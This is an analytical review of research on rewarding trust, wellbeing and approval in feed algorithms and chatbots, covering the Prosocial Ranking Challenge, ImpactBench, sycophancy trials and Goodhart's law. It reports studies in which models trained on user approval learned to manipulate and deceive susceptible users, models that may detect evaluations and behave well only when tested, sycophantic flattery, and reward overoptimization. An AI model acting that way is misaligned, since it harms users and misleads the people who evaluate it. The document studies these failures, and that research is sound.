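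Asking each user separately what they want to see can give everyone a more pleasant feed without improving relations between groups, which supports Stray's 2020 argument that user control isn't enough. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed had far fewer attacks and didn't shut out opponents. But they had only twenty tweets per person to choose from. A platform with thousands might find polite posts from the other side that users would welcome. The audit measured feelings about political groups right after each tweet, not trust.

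### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the largest and longest test so far and measured social trust. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, selected three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The sample was 9,386 Americans, with 2,729 in a control group.

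Of the five algorithms, "uprank bridging" ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning. A second version also ranked posts lower if they contained insults, moral outrage or similar features. "Challenging stereotypes" replaced some political posts with ones in which, for example, a conservative took a liberal position. "Diverse approval" replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. "Add news" inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

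The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk for those significant at the 5% level. Lower polarization is better, and higher is better in the other two columns.

| Algorithm | Polarization | Social trust | Experiences on the platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | -0.015 | 0.025 | -0.025 |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | -0.042* | 0.097* | -0.016 |
| Challenging stereotypes | -0.020 | 0.041 | -0.064* |
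| Diverse approval | -0.011 | 0.078 | -0.010 |
| Add news | -0.044* | 0.068 | -0.068* |
| All five combined | -0.027* | 0.062* | -0.038* |

The polarization index combines people's feelings toward both parties with how comfortable they are having friends in each. One component, the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other, fell by 1.5 points from an average of about 40. That fall wasn't significant at the 5% level on its own.

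Stray and colleagues measured social trust with the standard question, but replaced its two choices with a scale from 0 to 100. They report that trust rose by 1.7 points. This is the most direct evidence so far that changing a feed can change generalized trust, but it is fragile. Trust was a secondary outcome, one of about ten that the team examined, and the standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 3.3 points. The scale also ran from 0 ("most people can be trusted") to 100 ("you can't be too careful"), so the positive effect means more trust only if the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis.

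Even a real increase wouldn't show that people became better at judging strangers. That would require measuring how strangers behave, as in the wallet experiments. The increase could also be an average of very different effects, since only one of the five algorithms had a significant effect of its own.

The diverse approval algorithm came closest to Ovadya and Thorburn's idea of bridging-based ranking but had the smallest effect on polarization, which is disappointing for that idea. However, it isn't a fair test of Community Notes, because no Republicans or Democrats rated the posts. Instead, a language model predicted what the average member of each party would think, and the team didn't systematically check its predictions.

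People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues suspect that upsetting news and posts that contradict people's beliefs may be partly responsible. They found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy or support for political violence. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. This suggests that a less divisive feed need not drive users away, at least on X.

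About half of the sample answered a survey after the changes began, with no sign that the dropout rate differed between groups. Participants still saw their normal feeds on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller. The experiment also couldn't show what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everyone and publishers adapted. Stray and colleagues expect publishers to become more constructive, just as parties became more negative in Facebook's case. But publishers might also learn to attack people in a compassionate tone.

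### Calm and complaint

If tenants post furiously about a landlord who has left their building without heat, and the landlord replies with a polite statement about supply delays, an algorithm that rewards reasoning and penalizes moral outrage may well rank the statement first, even though the tenants are right. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the version that penalized outrage was the one with a significant effect on trust, so a platform can't assume it would get the same benefit without the penalty.

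Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. That is a sensible goal, but the classifier scores only a post's wording and can't check whether a complaint about broken heating is true. Piccardi and colleagues' design gives such complaints more protection. A political post had to express at least four of the eight attitudes before the extension moved it down, and participants could still find it by scrolling. An angry post about a broken boiler would probably stay where it was. A post accusing a party of planning to overturn an election, and urging people not to cooperate with it, might be moved down even if the accusation were accurate.

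Jia and colleagues found that participants didn't see the re-ranked feeds as a threat to free speech. But those participants were readers, and the people whose posts moved down have the most reason to object.

Requiring approval from both parties also disadvantages complaints that matter mainly to a small group within each. If deaf users report that emergency alerts have no captions, the average Republican and the average Democrat may both have little interest in the post. A bridging algorithm would then rank it low even though nobody disagreed with it or was hostile to it. Adding more viewpoint factors might not help, since a group of a few thousand people barely affects a model fitted to millions of ratings. A platform could reserve some places in the feed for posts that one small group rates as urgent, but someone would have to decide which groups qualify.

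## Scoring language models on users' wellbeing and relationships

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a feed algorithm picks from posts that people have already written. A developer can therefore score the chatbot's conversations, for example on whether it encouraged a lonely user to call a friend or to keep chatting. Researchers have built several tests that do this with staged conversations. A smaller number of experiments have studied how chatbots affect the people who use them.

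### How a conversation becomes a score

One of the broadest tests is ImpactBench, which the MIT Media Lab and its partners released in October 2026. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), explains that the test uses 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, some already published and some newly submitted by experts. Each metric describes one behavior and labels it as desirable (460 metrics) or harmful (349).

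One of their examples is a learner who can't choose between a design course and a programming course. The metric is whether the chatbot invites the learner to weigh the options instead of choosing for them. The test has four steps:

1. A language model writes three scenarios for the metric, each in a teenage and an adult version. A scenario sets out the user's circumstances and goal, along with moves to make at particular turns. On the third turn, the learner might stress that enrollment is about to close.
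2. Another language model plays the learner for up to six turns. Its instructions are to make the chatbot fail, and to change tactics if the chatbot deflects. The chatbot sees only the learner's messages.
3. A judging model reads the conversation and the metric, and decides whether the behavior occurred. A comparison of the two courses wouldn't count unless the chatbot also invited the learner to think them through. The judge doesn't know whether the metric labels the behavior as good or bad.
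4. A program turns the verdict into a pass or a fail. The chatbot passes if a desirable behavior occurred or a harmful one didn't.

Each chatbot has six conversations per metric, so testing ten chatbots on 809 metrics takes 48,540 conversations. Paying people to hold and grade that many would be slow and expensive, and the researchers would have to do it again for every new model.

Another problem is that Claude Sonnet 5, which played all the users, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which judged all the conversations, were also among the ten models being tested. Luna came second on both kinds of metric, just behind GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family. Their replies may deserve those scores, but a judge could also favor replies that resemble its own. Scoring the same conversations with a judge from another company would help show whether this happened.

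### What the ten models did

On average, the models showed desirable behavior in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided harmful behavior in 53.1% of the tests for it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out that the two kinds of metric test different behaviors, and the test format may also widen the gap, so the gap doesn't show that avoiding harm is harder for chatbots than helping.

Suppose a chatbot has a 90% chance of avoiding a harmful behavior on each of six turns, and a single lapse is enough to fail. It would pass 53.1% of the time (0.9⁶), which happens to be the average score. If a single instance of a desirable behavior is enough to pass, a chatbot could score 68.7% with about an 18% chance of that behavior on each turn. These calculations don't exactly describe how the actual scores arose, because real turns aren't independent and the judge has rules for chatbots that contradict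 themselves. Still, the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

Models differed much more in avoiding harm than in showing desirable behavior. Scores ranged from 29.8% to 68.4% for avoiding harm and from 59.2% to 75.1% for desirable behavior. In tests of whether models avoided harmful behavior related to social relationships, the worst model passed 17.3% and the best 83.3%. Developers' choices evidently matter, since some models already avoid most of the harmful behavior that others show.

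The most extreme results on relationships were:

| Behavior | Conversations passed |
|---|---|
| Deals constructively with the grievance behind a complaint | 98.3% |
| Coaches the user to set boundaries and confide in trusted people | 93.3% |
| Avoids excessive flattery | 36.7% |
| Avoids encouraging social isolation | 23.3% |
| Avoids pet names and endearments | 13.3% |
| Avoids inviting the user back for more conversation | 1.7% |

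Each row covers 60 conversations, so 1.7% means that one passed. The criterion may be too strict, since nearly every conversation fails it and friends also end conversations with "let me know how it goes". Archiwaranguprok and colleagues have the same doubt about a set of metrics on planning, which all ten models failed every time, and want to audit the metrics before blaming the models.

In one conversation, a simulated user complained that their sister had responded to their worries about work with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding. When the user pressed it to compare itself with the sister, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". A test of single replies would have missed this failure, because the first answers were fine.

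### Checking the judge

Nineteen outside experts, in fields such as psychology and communication, reviewed sampled conversations for 18 of the metrics. The judging model agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

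If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, the judge's 83.3% agreement is two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That gives a kappa of (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.667, which matches the reported figure.

This figure seems to come from a small sample. Only four metrics had enough overlapping reviews to produce a majority, with nine conversations each, or 36 in total. Thirty matches out of 36 is 83.3%, which is compatible with a true rate between about 68% and 92%.

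Two experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the metric, and they agreed least about whether a chatbot had supported someone's learning. The judge was compared with the experts' majority vote, which is easier to match than a single expert's verdict because it cancels out some individual quirks. When the researchers ran the judge three times on the same 240 conversations, it gave the same verdict all three times in 82.5% of them.

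Most of this noise averages out over thousands of conversations, but it matters for narrow comparisons. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) highlights that models were 20 percentage points worse with teenagers than with adults at avoiding cues that build emotional dependence. Each age group had 30 conversations on that metric, from ten models in three scenarios, so the gap amounts to six conversations. Across all the harmful behaviors, models did 2.7 points better with teenagers.

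The results also depend on the weights, as with any composite index. The main results count every conversation equally, so benchmarks with more metrics count for more. If every benchmark counts equally, Luna drops from second to fourth at avoiding harm. The public website, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, condenses the results into an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. In one comparison in the paper, Luna gets a B- for an overall score of 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69. Parents choosing a homework helper might well read too much into that difference.

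### What the score leaves out

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues make clear that ImpactBench measures models' behavior, not its effects on real users. If a chatbot passes a test for supporting independence, that doesn't mean it makes anyone more independent. Because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, the results also don't indicate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The six-turn conversations are too short for someone to become dependent on a chatbot or lose a skill.

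The tests also used the bare models, without the memory and safeguards that a company may add to its product. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and the researchers tried to prevent such detection but couldn't rule it out.

The score also leaves out other people. If a user complains about a sister, the sister never appears, and nobody measures how she is doing afterward. ImpactBench's social metrics cover a user's relationships, legal rights, culture, exposure to bias and information about the environment, but not whether strangers trust one another or how a town is faring. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues would like experts to add metrics on civic life. Separately, the Council on Tech and Social Cohesion is developing a benchmark of whether chatbots help people handle conflict, including by encouraging users to consider other perspectives.

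### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI that measured people rather than models. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness with a questionnaire scored from 1 to 4, and tracked how much people socialized and how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot.

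The differences in loneliness were tiny. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used the neutral voice finished 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed. People given personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own. A difference of 0.04 is about a twentieth of the standard deviation in loneliness at the start, which was 0.77. The expressive voice had a somewhat clearer effect on emotional dependence, which was 0.11 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale than among people who typed.

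Adjusting for time makes even these results hard to interpret. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes with text. If the voice kept people talking longer, and longer use was bad for them, the adjustment would remove that harm from the comparison.

People who used ChatGPT more finished the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But participants decided how long to talk, so someone who had a bad month might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

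Across the whole sample, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. The trial offers some guidance on whether to give a chatbot a voice, but it can't show whether using one at all makes people more or less lonely.

### Flattery and quarrels

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The Decoder describes a mild case. Someone had left trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top human answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their trash home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

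*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how this affects people. In one, 804 people imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either backed or criticized them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were with flattery.

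| | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right (1–7 scale) | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7 scale) | -1.45 points | -0.49 points |
| Perceived quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that the model is moral and honest | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Users trusted the flattering chatbot more even though it gave worse advice, so a company that measured only users' trust would have counted the flattery as an improvement.

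The effects on quarrels are probably smaller than the table suggests. In the experiment with real quarrels, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the gap may come from people it talked into apologizing. Nobody had voted on who was at fault in these quarrels, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up.

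Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. It reports that the 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

### Three weeks of agreement

In a later trial with a fairer comparison, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it in 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where blind support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

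After their conversations, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one, and rated their chatbot as more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

A company that surveyed its users after each chat would have concluded that flattery was good for them, and if it had counted the hours they spent with friends, it would have found no difference. The harm showed up only in users' answers to a question about their other relationships.

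Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. That fits their explanation, but the researchers didn't manipulate the gap, so something else could have both narrowed it and lowered satisfaction.

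The satisfaction question was exploratory, and the effect was small. The main results compare the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, so they don't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot. The trial is still the best evidence so far that a chatbot's style can affect how people feel about their relationships with other people.

### When approval becomes the reward

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, well above the third expected by chance, so training a model on choices like these would teach it to flatter users. People who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

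In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

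Researchers had already produced more extreme behavior in the laboratory. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

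Training can reward a model for manipulating only a few users. If manipulation raises approval from 50% to 90% among 2% of users, average approval rises by only 0.8 percentage points. But a model that can identify those users loses no approval from the other 98%, so training reinforces the manipulation. An auditor who sampled ordinary conversations would probably miss it. Williams and colleagues also tried using a judging model to filter out bad replies during training. This helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation. Their models are now old and their users were simulated, so the experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how common it is in products.

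Anthropic has studied conversations between real users and its Claude models. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million of these conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In one such pattern, Claude wrote an entire personal message that the user then seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people talked about relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential for harm. The study couldn't follow users to see whether harm occurred, but it suggests that the conflict between approval and good advice also exists outside experiments.

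### Flourishing as the measure of success

If approval is a bad reward, a developer might try to reward wellbeing directly. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, argue that human flourishing should be a primary measure of success for AI. They divide flourishing into six parts: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. The relational part would combine survey answers about loneliness, belonging and trust with records of activities such as volunteering. They weight the six parts and add them to get an overall flourishing score, F.

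They propose judging a project by its Return on Flourishing, which is the change in F divided by the resources invested. They also suggest adding F to the objective of an AI system:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is whatever the system pursues now, such as profit or engagement, and α and β are weights. The choice of weights can decide which version of a system scores highest, as in a feed formula that adds predicted satisfaction to watch time. Ruan and colleagues want β to grow as AI makes goods more abundant, and they want the public to help set the weights instead of leaving them to the company.

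The formula is a weighted sum, so a gain in one part can make up for a loss in another. This conflicts with the paper's safeguards, under which Ruan and colleagues would reject any project that pushed an important part of flourishing below an agreed threshold or badly hurt one group. In their hypothetical example, a company's use of AI raises output by 15% but leaves workers with less autonomy and financial security. The company has to redesign it, although a system that simply maximized R could accept the trade-off.

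*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), which introduced one of the benchmarks that ImpactBench absorbed, handles this a little better. It scores models on seven dimensions, including close social relationships, and Ruan and colleagues note that it combines the scores with a geometric mean. This penalizes a low score more heavily than an ordinary average would, but it doesn't set a minimum score for any dimension. A model that scored 90 on six dimensions and 10 on relationships would have an ordinary average of 78.6 but a geometric mean of 65.8.

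Return on Flourishing also has flaws. It ranks a project that raises F by 1 point for $10,000 above one that raises it by 10 points for $200,000, even if the money for the larger project is available. The formula also subtracts the earlier level of F from the later one, which credits a project with changes that would have happened anyway. Ruan and colleagues say elsewhere that the comparison should be with what would have happened without the project, which is the better method. Some of their suggested indicators are also risky as targets. Divorce rates, for example, would fall if divorce became harder to get.

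The paper sometimes calls flourishing a governing objective for AI systems, but it also says the method isn't ready to serve as a reward function. The more cautious position is right for now, because nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial.

### Whether developers train on such scores

OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5, according to the model's system card (2025), a document describing its safety testing. Like ImpactBench's scores, these rate the model's behavior, but they cover only sycophancy. They don't measure whether users later felt less lonely or got on better with their families.

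Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers use failures on autonomy, learning and dependence in training, but don't report that any developer has. Ruan and colleagues don't name a developer that trains on flourishing either. Training on the outcomes themselves would involve the same delay that makes trust hard to use in a ranking formula.

Using ImpactBench for training would take little technical work, because its judge already gives each conversation a yes-or-no verdict that a training algorithm could use as a reward. But the model would be learning to get favorable verdicts from GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge, in short conversations with simulated users. It might also learn to recognize the test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 among their evidence that models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated.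 A model that behaved well only during evaluations could earn a better nutrition label without changing how it treats real users.

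## How optimization separates the score from the thing measured

Goodhart's law predicts that a chatbot's nutrition label will become less informative to parents once developers start training for a good grade, but it doesn't explain how. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In each, someone has a goal they can't observe directly and optimizes a proxy until it no longer tracks the goal. Several mechanisms often operate at once.

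### Selecting for luck

Regressional failure is the simplest kind, and it affects every imperfect measure. The option with the highest score tends to be one whose score was raised by error. For example, a foundation might use survey answers to look for the town where people are most willing to trust strangers with money. The town with the highest score is probably a trusting place where the people surveyed also happened to be more trusting than the town as a whole.

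If the proxy and the goal both follow a bell curve and are jointly normal, the size of the effect is easy to work out. Measure each in standard deviations from its average:

expected goal = correlation × proxy

Carlin and colleagues compared countries' survey scores with the amounts people sent in the trust game and found a correlation of 0.29. If the same correlation held for towns, towns that scored 3 standard deviations above average on the survey would average only 0.29 × 3 = 0.87 standard deviations above the mean in the game. Nearly one in five of them would be less trusting than the typical town.

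Searching more towns brings smaller and smaller gains. The best of about 500 towns will score roughly 3 standard deviations above average on the survey. Reaching 4 takes about 20,000 towns and raises the expected goal by only another 0.29. But under these assumptions, more searching never makes the result worse.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it. A town's score from 50 interviews should be discounted more than a score from 5,000, and this may change which town ranks first. If every score is equally noisy, discounting corrects the foundation's expectations but doesn't change the ranking.

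### Rare, enormous errors

This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. Some errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge ones are rare but much more common than in a bell curve.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 versions of an app. For 999 of them, it measures the effect on trust exactly, and those effects follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The last version has no effect on trust, but a bug hides the survey from anyone who has just made a complaint, so the version appears to raise trust by 20 points. The best of the other versions raises trust by about 3.2 points. If the company launches the version with the highest score, it gains no trust. If it instead picked at random from the ten highest-scoring versions, it would gain about 2.4 points on average.

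*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the general case in which a proxy equals the goal plus an error. The damage is weak when the errors follow a bell curve. But if the errors have a thick enough tail, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score there predicts a worse result on the goal.

Developers usually rely on a penalty to keep chatbot training under control. The penalty grows as the chatbot's behavior moves away from the original model's, a distance usually measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward have heavy tails. If one answer in 1,000 earned an absurd reward of 10,000, the average reward would rise by 10 while the other 999 answers stayed the same. The chatbot's behavior would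 have barely changed, so it would incur almost no penalty, and users would be no better off. The paper also shows that when errors have light tails and are unrelated to quality, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the real result.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched directly for text with extreme scores, they found only modest scores. That is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the researchers doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice.

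Survey answers have an advantage here because their scale has a maximum, such as 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper limit prevents this kind of failure. Facebook's interaction points had no such limit, and a few posts reached a billion points.

### Correlations that break when someone acts on them

A company that tries to change a town's score takes a greater risk than the foundation, which was choosing among existing towns. A family that moves to a high-trust town benefits from whatever made the town trusting, but a company that raises the score of the family's current town may not help them at all. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal failure.

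In one of their versions, how strangers behave affects what people hear about strangers, which affects how people answer the trust question. If a platform removes every crime report from its feed, the answers will probably improve while strangers behave exactly as before. A rise of 3 standard deviations in the score would then bring an expected gain of zero, not 0.87. The survey would also stop being a useful source of information about strangers, because the answers would depend on the feed.

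The proxy and the goal can also be correlated because they share a cause. Fair courts might make people both more honest and more willing to say that others are honest, so a government that improved its courts could raise both. A company that filled people's feeds with cheerful stories about honesty would affect only what they say, even though it was relying on the same correlation.

Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes a proxy outside the range where anyone had observed its relationship to the target. In the surrogate example, the platform's records linked each local group a person joined to a 2-point higher chance of a trusting answer. Most people in such records would have joined one or two groups. A recommender that signed someone up for 40 would predict an 80-point gain, but the person would more likely mute all the notifications. The relationship can also change direction.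 If 60% of people say they trust the government, a rise of a few points probably means more trust, but at 95% the same rise might mean that people are more afraid.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. If a neighborhood app displays mutual friends as a sign of reliability, a swindler will collect mutual friends before offering roof repairs. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from cases where the people in charge create the problem by rewarding high scores, as when Chinese officials coached survey respondents because their own performance reviews depended on the results.

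In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that such reactions should normally be expected. The harder a system exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason other people, institutions and programs have to change what they do, and the sooner the pattern disappears. This is a position paper, and it uses a hypothetical example of a Friday night when rival booking programs leave fully booked restaurants empty. But the responses of publishers and political parties to Facebook's 2018 formula fit the argument well.

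### What the score leaves out

A proxy can fail even when it perfectly measures everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about several things but can put only some of them into the objective. Its example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The designer wants the highest total across all four. The model represents limited attention and screen space by requiring that the squares of the attributes add up to no more than 100.

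Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality. Here is how that might go, with starting values chosen for illustration and no attribute allowed to fall below zero:

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
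| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the system does good, because revenue and engagement were low and raising them was worth losing a little diversity. But its objective doesn't measure diversity, so it keeps reducing it past the best point, and the overall result is worse than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this result extends beyond the example. Any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually do unlimited damage if getting more of one attribute eventually requires giving up some of another, the trade eventually stops being worthwhile, and the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Choosing a better subset of attributes doesn't prevent this. For example, a platform that optimized only diversity and community wellbeing would end up with no revenue and negligible engagement.

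So adding a trust score to an objective fixes one omission but would still leave out privacy, accurate news and the freedom to complain. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because real goals don't always compete. In Meta's test of its survey model, ratings and engagement rose together. But the first two rows of the table show the same pattern, so early success is weak evidence about what happens later.

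### Overoptimizing a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer, then optimized against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

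One method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is how far the answers have moved from the original model's (the square root of the KL divergence), α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the proxy goes wrong. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, the best stopping point, and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β, where the whole improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues came up with the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it held at 60,000.

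Normally distributed noise can't produce a fall like this. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal failure. In their example, longer answers are usually better in the training data, so a reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Larger reward models and more data both delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. Retraining the reward model on fresh judgments should also help, but Gao and colleagues calculated that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four.

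Those were GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, later repeated the exercise with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, 500 times as much data raises that gain by about 40%. The theory also implies that the distance the model may safely move during optimization (its KL divergence) should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

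These experiments used an AI model in place of human judges, so they show how a proxy fails to match a fixed judge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people's judgments can also introduce error, for example when they choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

### Changing the person who answers

An AI system that talks to the people who answer a survey on an attitude such as trust can raise the score by changing how those people judge.

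*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the standard mathematics of reward to people whose preferences change. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

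In another example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want. The first time, the system loses 100 points because Bob dislikes it. But the experience makes him like conspiracy theories, and the system gains 100 points each time it shows him more. The total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so if the system plans more than two steps ahead, the highest-scoring policy is to change Bob's preferences.

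The same arithmetic applies to trust. Say an app asks Nadia every week, on a scale from 0 to 10, how far she trusts the people who come through her apartment building. She answers 4, because the front door doesn't lock and someone keeps stealing packages. The app's reward is the sum of her answers over 12 weeks, and it has three options:

- Do nothing. She answers 4 every week, for a total of 48.
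- Help the residents get the lock repaired. This takes six weeks, after which the thefts stop and she answers 6. The total is 6 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 60.
- Persuade her that she worries too much. She finds this irritating and answers 3 in the first week, then comes around and answers 7. The total is 3 + 11 × 7 = 80.

Persuasion is the optimal policy, and the door still doesn't lock.

Shortening the planning horizon works badly as a remedy here. If the app looked only one week ahead, it would leave Nadia alone, but it would also never deal with the lock. At two weeks, persuasion already scores 10 points, against 8 for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues point out that short horizons also create bad incentives, such as clickbait, which brings an immediate gain but loses users' confidence later.

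"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of deciding which version of a person should judge the outcome, and finds fault with all of them. Using the person's original views can stop them from ever changing their mind. Using their final views lets the system manipulate them. The most cautious option allows only influence that every version of the person would prefer to inaction, and in several of the paper's examples the system can then do nothing at all.

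The app's options above are invented, and how worried we should be depends on how persuasive a system is. But when Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' approval, the chatbots learned to manipulate the susceptible users, so training can produce this kind of policy without anyone designing it.

Carroll and colleagues also complicate the case for a simple ban on influence. The same numbers as in Bob's example could describe influence that seems welcome, such as a therapist or teacher changing someone's outlook, and the rewards alone don't distinguish the two cases. For trust, however, we can also consider accuracy, because Nadia's answer is partly a belief about how other people behave, and that belief can be right or wrong.

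### Trust and trustworthiness

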